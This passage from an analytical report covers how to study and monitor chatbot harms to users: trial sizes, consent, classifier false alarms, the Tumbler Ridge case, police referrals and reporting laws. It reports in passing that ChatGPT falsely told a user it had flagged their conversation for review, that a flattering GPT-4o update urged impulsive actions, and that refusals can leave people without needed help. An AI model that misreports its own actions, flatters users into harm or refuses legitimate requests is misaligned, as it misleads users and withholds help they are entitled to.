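| 20 in 100 | 15 in 100 | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 26.6 in 100,000 | 29.3 in 100,000 | 6.2 million |

The last row represents a 10% rise in the yearly rate of first psychotic episodes. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues designed their trial of 625 people to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Every participant has a loneliness score and so adds information about loneliness, but when an outcome affects 1 person in 10,000, almost all participants provide evidence only that it is rare.

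No university could recruit 470,000 people for a trial and follow them all closely, but that is less than 0.05% of the people who use OpenAI's ChatGPT each week. Countries with national health registers, such as Denmark and Sweden, could count the outcomes, but these registers don't record who uses a chatbot. A large trial would therefore need a company to provide the chatbots and, ideally, outcome data from a register.

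Case-control studies need far fewer people because they begin with those who have already been harmed. If a fifth of unharmed users had received a particular kind of risky reply, about 170 harmed and 170 unharmed people would be enough to detect an odds ratio of 2. That is a realistic number for a few large hospitals, so a case-control study is probably the best design for outside researchers to start with. However, it has a greater risk of confounding, which a larger sample wouldn't fix.

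### Consent from people in crisis and people in the logs

Someone in a manic episode may agree to let strangers read a year of private messages without properly weighing the risks. Researchers should ask people to join while they are well, as in the medication trial, or after they have recovered. Researchers should also check later that participants still consent, since someone who donated a log in the first weeks after a crisis may come to regret it. When someone has died, relatives can decide whether to share the log, as some did for the Stanford study, but it may contain things the person was hiding from them.

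Studies of existing medical records often go ahead without individual consent, as Bergson and colleagues' did under a waiver from their ethics board. A waiver is reasonable for searching clinical notes that a hospital already holds, but chat logs deserve more protection because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor.

The logs also contain information about people who haven't agreed to its use. A wife who describes her marriage to ChatGPT may reveal her husband's drinking, debts and medical history. Asking everyone named in a log for permission would be impossible and could be dangerous, for example if the husband is violent. Researchers can remove names before they read the logs, keep the text on secure computers and publish as little of it as possible. The Human Line removed identifiers from the logs it passed to the Stanford team, and Moore and colleagues say they won't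 release the logs in full. Even without names, a distinctive story can identify someone, especially if a newspaper has already reported it.

### When a researcher sees danger

Researchers who read a conversation as it happens may learn that someone is about to hurt themselves or another person, and they would then need to intervene. Before the study starts, they should decide which messages to alert a clinician about, how quickly the clinician must respond and when to call emergency services. They should also explain this plan to participants before they agree to take part, even though some will then say less to the chatbot.

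The AI Security Institute automated part of this in its trial by using a live filter on GPT-4o's replies. Participants also received information about mental health support after each session. But the filter checked only the chatbot's replies, so it could have passed a harmless answer to a person in serious danger. A study of people at higher risk would need to check the users' messages too.

If researchers remove names from chat logs, they may be unable to help when they find a threat, because nobody on the team will know whom to call. A separate organisation could keep the list that connects logs to people and open it only in an emergency.

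When a clinician rescues a participant, for example by persuading them to restart a drug, researchers can no longer see what the chatbot would have led to. They should therefore count each rescue as an outcome and report the number in each group.

Trials also need rules for stopping early. An independent board, but not the researchers, should see the results as they come in. If the board looked twice and stopped whenever the difference passed the usual 5% test, the chance of a false positive would rise to about 8%. A common solution is to require much stronger evidence at the halfway point, such as a result that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time. The board should need less evidence to act on signs of danger. In the medication trial, a single death after a reply that the filter should have blocked would be enough to justify a pause.

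### Independence and the Facebook experiment

Researchers should disclose company funding, even though it doesn't prove that a study is biased. Moore and colleagues disclose that the Stanford study received computing credits from OpenAI and Google and a gift from OpenAI. In a large trial, the company would also control the chatbot and most of the data. The researchers should therefore publish their analysis plan in advance, hold the outcome records themselves and have a contract that lets them publish whatever they find. Zhao and colleagues' browser extension shows that outsiders can run some experiments without a company's permission.

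A 2014 paper shows what can go wrong when a company and a university run an experiment together without sharing responsibility for it. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock described how Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer positive posts from friends and others saw fewer negative ones, and the researchers then measured the emotional words in the users' own posts. The effects were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations.

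Nobody had asked these users whether they wanted to take part. The paper relied on their agreement to Facebook's data policy as consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, decided its ethics board didn't need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment itself. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about the lack of consent and of any chance to opt out.

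The experiment had more participants than a trial would need to detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, so companies can run studies of that size. But a small average effect is a poor excuse for skipping consent. The 689,003 participants would have included thousands of people with depression, and the published averages can't show how the change affected them.

### Companies already test their products

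Companies routinely give different versions of a product to different users and keep the one that performs better, usually without asking an ethics board. OpenAI tested its flattering April 2025 update this way, and later wrote that the users who tried it had seemed to like it. Strict rules for researchers may therefore seem pointless, or even harmful, if they delay a careful study of a safeguard while companies can still release a worse model to everyone.

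In experiments published in 2019, Meyer and colleagues found that people often object to randomly testing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. This objection makes little sense if nobody knows which policy is better, because imposing one on everyone exposes more people to a possible mistake. A company that avoids trials for fear of criticism may learn less about its product without making anybody safer.

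But weak oversight of product tests doesn't justify weakening the oversight of research. Product tests usually measure whether people like a change and keep using the chatbot, and those measures can look good even when some users come to harm. Researchers who recruit people because they are ill or suicidal also take on duties to them that a company may not have when it tests a new button colour.

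The level of review should depend on a test's risk, whoever runs it. A trial that adds a warning to an existing chatbot could get approval within days. A test that might change what a chatbot tells people about their medication or suicidal thoughts should need outside review, informed consent where possible, and someone with the power to stop it, even if the company calls it product development.

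## What should companies monitor after release?

Tests before release will always miss some problems, so companies also have to watch what happens afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that the company had missed the problem before launch. Companies can't use users' approval as a sign of safety. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later wrote that this kind of feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Claude's users also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief.

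### Following a person over weeks

Bowen Wan's messages show why checking messages one at a time isn't enough. A question about lowering a dose and a complaint about feeling confused are each ordinary, but together, over four weeks, the messages described someone coming off an epilepsy drug and getting worse. Morrin and colleagues point out that people can deteriorate even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe, because they sleep less, withdraw from others and use the chatbot compulsively. They suggest tracking how certain a user becomes of an idea, whether the user still considers evidence against it, and how many exchanges pass before the first sign of risk.

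The cases in earlier sections suggest what to look for:

| Action | Signs of a plan | Signs that it has begun | What to ask later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping medication | A schedule of falling doses, or a wish to hide it from the doctor | New symptoms after a reduced dose | Does the prescriber know, and how do you feel? |
| Cutting off family | A request for help with a final message | Calls the user has decided not to answer | Are you in touch with anyone? |
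| Risking savings or a job | A date for resigning, or talk of borrowing | A payment or resignation the user mentions | What did it cost, and would you do it again? |
| Violence | A named target or a date | A purchase or a journey | None, because a person should review it at once |

With the user's permission, a chatbot with memory could ask the questions in the last column a week later. The company should also ask them of a random sample of users whose conversations its software didn't flag. Otherwise it will learn only about the cases the software already detects.

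### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose that a company builds a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into risky and safe, to find actions that users will regret. It catches 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags only 1% of the other conversations. At the rate of 0.018% that Sharma and colleagues estimated for Claude, a million conversations would contain 180 true cases. The classifier would catch 162 of them. It would also flag 1% of the remaining 999,820 conversations, or 9,998. The share of alerts that are correct would be:

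162 ÷ (162 + 9,998) ≈ 1.6%.

There would be about 62 false alarms for every correct alert. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about a million alerts a day. If staff spent five minutes on each, the company would need more than 10,000 people reading eight hours a day.

The company could improve this by making the classifier stricter or by having people check its alerts. With invented but plausible error rates, a million conversations would give:

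| Method | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original classifier | 162 | 9,998 | 1.6% |
| The same alerts after staff dismiss 95% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones | 146 | 500 | 23% |
| A stricter classifier that catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The stricter classifier is right far more often, but it misses half the cases. Following people over time offers a better tradeoff. Suppose that 0.018% of users are heading for a harmful act, and that the original classifier checks two of each user's conversations. One alert raises the chance that a user is heading for a harmful act to 1.6%. If the two checks were independent, a second alert would raise it to about 59%. In practice they wouldn't be, because someone writing a thriller will set off the same false alarm repeatedly. A second alert would still raise the chance, but to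 less than 59%.

It is also hard to find out how many cases a classifier misses. If it misses 10%, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only about two missed cases. The 0.018% covers actions that users had already taken and regretted, but a system meant to prevent harm has to recognise a plan before the user acts on it, which is probably harder.

### What an alert can justify

If 1.6% of the people who receive a response are in trouble, the response is worth making when its benefit to one of them outweighs the combined burden on about 62 people who are not. Some responses easily meet this standard.

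| Response | Cost to someone flagged by mistake | Is a 1.6% chance enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A gentler or more careful reply | A slightly less direct answer | Yes |
| A question, such as whether the doctor knows | A few seconds | Yes |
| A pointer to a pharmacist, friend or helpline | Some irritation, more if it keeps happening | Usually |
| A member of staff reads the conversation | A loss of privacy | Only if the possible harm is grave |
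| A message to a relative or friend | Embarrassment, or danger if the contact is abusive | No |
| A call to the police | A search, an arrest or a frightening visit | No |

It is worth asking 63 people whether their doctor knows about a change of medication if the question slows down one of them, but it would be absurd to send the police to 63 homes because one person may be about to send a text they will regret.

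False alarms are a bigger problem when monitoring for violence, because planned attacks are much rarer than regretted messages. Suppose 1,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users were planning an attack. The same classifier would catch 900 of them and wrongly flag about 10 million other people, so roughly one alert in 11,000 would be correct. Nobody could responsibly call the police on that basis. A company needs a much stricter classifier, people who read the flagged conversations in context, and a rule for how much evidence justifies a call.

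### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and wounded several others, as Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. It had software, human reviewers and a rule in place at the time.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the attacker's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the attacker's name, the company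 discovered a second account used by the same person and gave it to the police.

The difficulty was the threshold. False alarms alone can't explain the decision, because people had read the flagged material. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who thought in June 2025 that nothing was imminent may well have been right. A rule that depends on imminence will miss people who are dangerous but not yet ready to act.

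OpenAI at first defended the threshold, arguing that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026). After ministers summoned the company and threatened to regulate, O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account if discovered today. Its reviewers no longer expect a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the thresholds in its software.

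O'Leary said some of these changes were made "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when they took effect and got no answer. If the rules changed before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned.

Nobody can be sure that a referral would have prevented the attack. Police might have found grounds to intervene in June 2025, or they might have spoken to a teenager and found nothing they could act on. To judge the old threshold fairly, an inquiry would need to know how many people OpenAI had banned on similar evidence and how many of them went on to hurt anyone. The reviewers' decision would look more reasonable than this case alone suggests if only one person out of thousands did, and much worse if it was one out of 20.

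The dispute has moved to the courts, where Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026) counted 30 new suits over the shooting by early September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a suit that British Columbia filed in California, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn police about conversations it had flagged. OpenAI maintains that what it saw in June 2025 fell short of its threshold, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

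### What companies do at the end of 2026

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how software flags conversations for trained staff, who read them in context and consider the user's earlier behaviour. Staff can dismiss the alert, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The company also rightly acknowledges that some risks appear only as a pattern across conversations, but it hasn't published how well its software finds such patterns.

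OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't break these down by country or type of threat, say how many led to arrests, or give figures for any earlier quarter. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It has over a billion weekly users and made about one referral for every five million of them, so it is clearly very selective. But we can't tell from the number of referrals alone whether it refers too many people or too few.

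Rijo describes a case in which a referral led to the detention of a Brazilian farmer, whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

The other case, in Florida, had more evidence from outside the chat. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) describes a 25-year-old former bank analyst who told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI. When local police visited the woman, she had screenshots of his harassing and threatening messages. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박,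 2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. He may never have intended to kill her, but he was already stalking her, and the referral brought her help.

In Florida, too, the police file contained only the man's side of the conversation. That may be enough to assess a threat, but not to work out whether the chatbot encouraged it. Companies should hand over both sides, even though the chatbot's replies may embarrass them.

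OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, according to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including particular figures.

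Practice falls short of these policies. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing material. Parents who link their account to a teenager's are supposed to get an alert if OpenAI detects acute distress. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no alert about it arrived. The software should be able to recognize explicit talk of suicide even with the limited history of a new account.

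Adult users can choose a trusted contact whom OpenAI may notify if the user seems to need support. OpenAI said in April that the feature was coming, and Feedbagel's *OpenAI Scans ChatGPT Conversations and Reports Threats to Law Enforcement* lists its launch. This is a good idea because users choose the contact while they are well. It will miss people who never turn it on and those who have already cut off everyone they trusted.

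Less is public about other companies. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported a user to the police, one over alleged threats to its chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report. But Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how often conversations go wrong, in a study by Sharma and colleagues. Neither company publishes what happened to the people it flagged.

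### Recording harm before anyone knows the cause

Drug regulators face a similar problem, because a trial of a few thousand people before a medicine goes on sale will usually miss a harm that affects one in 10,000. They therefore collect reports of adverse events, which are harms that occur after someone uses a product, recorded before anyone has decided what caused them. In the United States, a drug company must report any serious and unexpected adverse event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, whether or not it thinks its drug was responsible. A usable report needs only an identifiable patient, a person who reported the event, a suspected drug and the event itself.

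A rotavirus vaccine shows how monitoring after release can work. American doctors began giving it to infants in 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in vaccinated babies. Some babies develop this condition anyway, so the reports did not prove that the vaccine was the cause, but they were enough for officials to suspend it and start studies. Those studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

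Analysts look for such signals by comparing products. Suppose that a reporting system receives 600 reports about one version of a chatbot, 30 of which involve someone stopping medication. It receives 2,000 reports about all other versions, 40 of which involve this. The proportional reporting ratio is:

(30 ÷ 600) ÷ (40 ÷ 2,000) = 5% ÷ 2% = 2.5.

The numbers are invented. Analysts often treat a ratio above 2 as a reason to look more closely. The ratio isn't a relative risk, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. A newspaper story about one version could produce the same ratio by prompting that version's users to report events. A case-control study could then test whether the signal is real.

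Nothing like this exists for chatbots. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on the press. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used 9,705 entries from three of them and represented each entry by a single media article. Someone who loses their savings is unlikely to appear in these databases if the press doesn't cover it.

Users often can't report harm to the company from inside the chat. When Allan Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him, it told him that it had flagged their conversation for review, and he believed he had reported a serious fault. Futurism reports that this was false, because ChatGPT has no way to trigger a review.

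A chatbot version of adverse-event reporting would need a form that users, relatives and doctors can find without asking the chatbot. Each report should record what the person did, when, and what harm followed. The company should attach the exact model version, memory settings and any hidden instructions, and preserve the chat log with the user's consent. An outside body should hold the reports, along with figures for how many people used each version and for how long, so researchers can estimate rates.

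Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised adverse-event data with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They want the data to include borderline cases, where a pattern of use looked worrying but no harm followed. Such cases would help fill the biggest gap in their own study, which had no comparison group. They also ask companies to publish the results of safety experiments, whatever the outcome.

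### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing to a reporting law. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, they must also report the number of such referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People harmed by a violation of the law can sue.

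The number of crisis referrals will be difficult to interpret. A company could report twice as many because more of its users were suicidal, because its software improved, or because it began showing a helpline number to anyone who mentioned feeling sad. The law doesn't require companies to report what happened to these users afterwards, and the annual report doesn't cover medication, money, family estrangement or violence. It is also unclear how far the law applies to general assistants such as ChatGPT, because it exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

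No federal law appears to require AI companies to report such harms. Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. But whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, and OpenAI's terms say that ChatGPT isn't for diagnosis or treatment. Federal law does require online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find. OpenAI can evidently count sensitive events and publish the totals. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of such material for the first half of 2026 and 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, up from the 75 it reported for the previous six months.

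The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. These include any that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, which could cover some of the cases in this report. But the duty applies only if the model led to the harm, which is usually what is disputed. A company that believes its chatbot played no part may report nothing, whereas a drug company in the same position would have to report.

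Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires hosting services to alert the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life. Lawyers disagree about how far it covers private conversations with a chatbot.

### Privacy

This kind of monitoring means a company analyses what people write about their marriages, illnesses and worst thoughts. One former OpenAI reviewer told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that the job felt like reading people's diaries. If only 1.6% of alerts are correct, nearly everyone whose conversation a reviewer opens has done nothing to warrant it. Following people for weeks is more intrusive because the company has to keep a running file on their state of mind. A hacker, an employer or a hostile government could use that file.

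The strongest objection to this monitoring is that it intrudes on users' privacy, and better software only partly answers it. Companies can reduce the intrusion by examining and storing only what each response requires. A chatbot can give a gentler answer or ask a question without anyone reading the conversation or storing a label against the user's name. Researchers can study overall rates from summaries, as Sharma and colleagues did. Staff need to open a conversation only when the possible harm is grave, and the company can delete the risk record after a set period if nothing further happens.

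If OpenAI follows these limits and deletes its records after 90 days, families and researchers will lose the logs they need to find out what happened. Letting users opt in to longer storage would be a reasonable compromise, though the people who most need the record may not think to do so.

Geist argues for more transparency instead of more reports to the police. Transparency is worth having, since outsiders can't judge a company's threshold for reporting if they haven't seen it. But publishing statistics isn't enough when a company has read a detailed and believable threat to a named person, so transparency can't fully replace police reports.

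### People who stop confiding

People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it will report them. Intrusive thoughts about hurting a baby are common among new parents and rarely acted on, but a parent who has them could be terrified of a visit from the police or social services. If that parent stops talking to the chatbot and tells nobody else, they lose whatever help it would have given.

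Psychotherapy offers some evidence on whether a duty to report threats saves lives. In 1976, California's highest court ruled in *Tarasoff* that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people their patients threaten, and many American states then adopted similar duties. In a 2014 study, Edwards compared states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients became less candid or therapists avoided dangerous patients. An effect that large is hard to believe, since few killers are likely to have been in therapy at the time, and states that adopted such laws may have differed in other ways. But it is a reason not to assume that a duty to report will save lives.

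Supporters of monitoring can reply that OpenAI already scans conversations and calls the police, so users face the risk in any case, but without a clear idea of what would prompt a call. A published threshold, with examples, could reassure a new parent that a frightening thought is not a threat. It might also teach a few would-be attackers what to leave out, although people who plan carefully can already avoid telling a chatbot. Companies could measure whether monitoring deters users from speaking openly by asking them what they have decided not to write, and by checking whether people mention suicidal thoughts less often after a policy change.

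An alert to a user's trusted contact can also put the user in danger. A woman who uses a chatbot to plan how to leave a violent partner may have named that partner as her trusted contact years earlier. Before sending an alert, the company should check whether the conversation mentions the contact and, if possible, ask the user.

### Chatbots that refuse too much

A company that fears lawsuits can easily reduce its alerts by having the chatbot refuse to discuss anything difficult, but refusals can also do harm. Morrin and colleagues cite research on crisis lines, where callers often improve while they are talking and a sudden disconnection can interrupt their recovery. They accept that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful, but they argue that companies should use evidence to decide how conversations end.

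OpenAI's plan to end conversations that fixate on violence deserves this kind of scrutiny. It would stop a chatbot from encouraging someone, as Sarai did with Jaswant Singh Chail. But it could also leave an angry person alone at a dangerous moment, or send them to a less careful, unmonitored service. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account shows that shutting a user out may achieve little. Moore and colleagues propose instead that trained crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation. This would be impossible with a million alerts a day, but it might work for the small number that remain after human review.

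Refusals also affect people who were never at risk. OpenAI's new limits on describing past mass attacks apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so a historian or a survivor gets the same reduced answer as an admirer of the killer. That may be justified if the detail helps attackers and few others need it. Refusing to discuss a drug's side effects would be much harder to defend, because many people need that information and some will stop taking the drug if they can't get it.

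Companies should count unhelpful refusals as carefully as dangerous replies. A reporting form could include a box for people who asked for help and got a helpline number instead, and companies could follow up to ask what they did next. Randomised trials of safeguards would show whether cautious replies lead people to consult a doctor, another chatbot or nobody.
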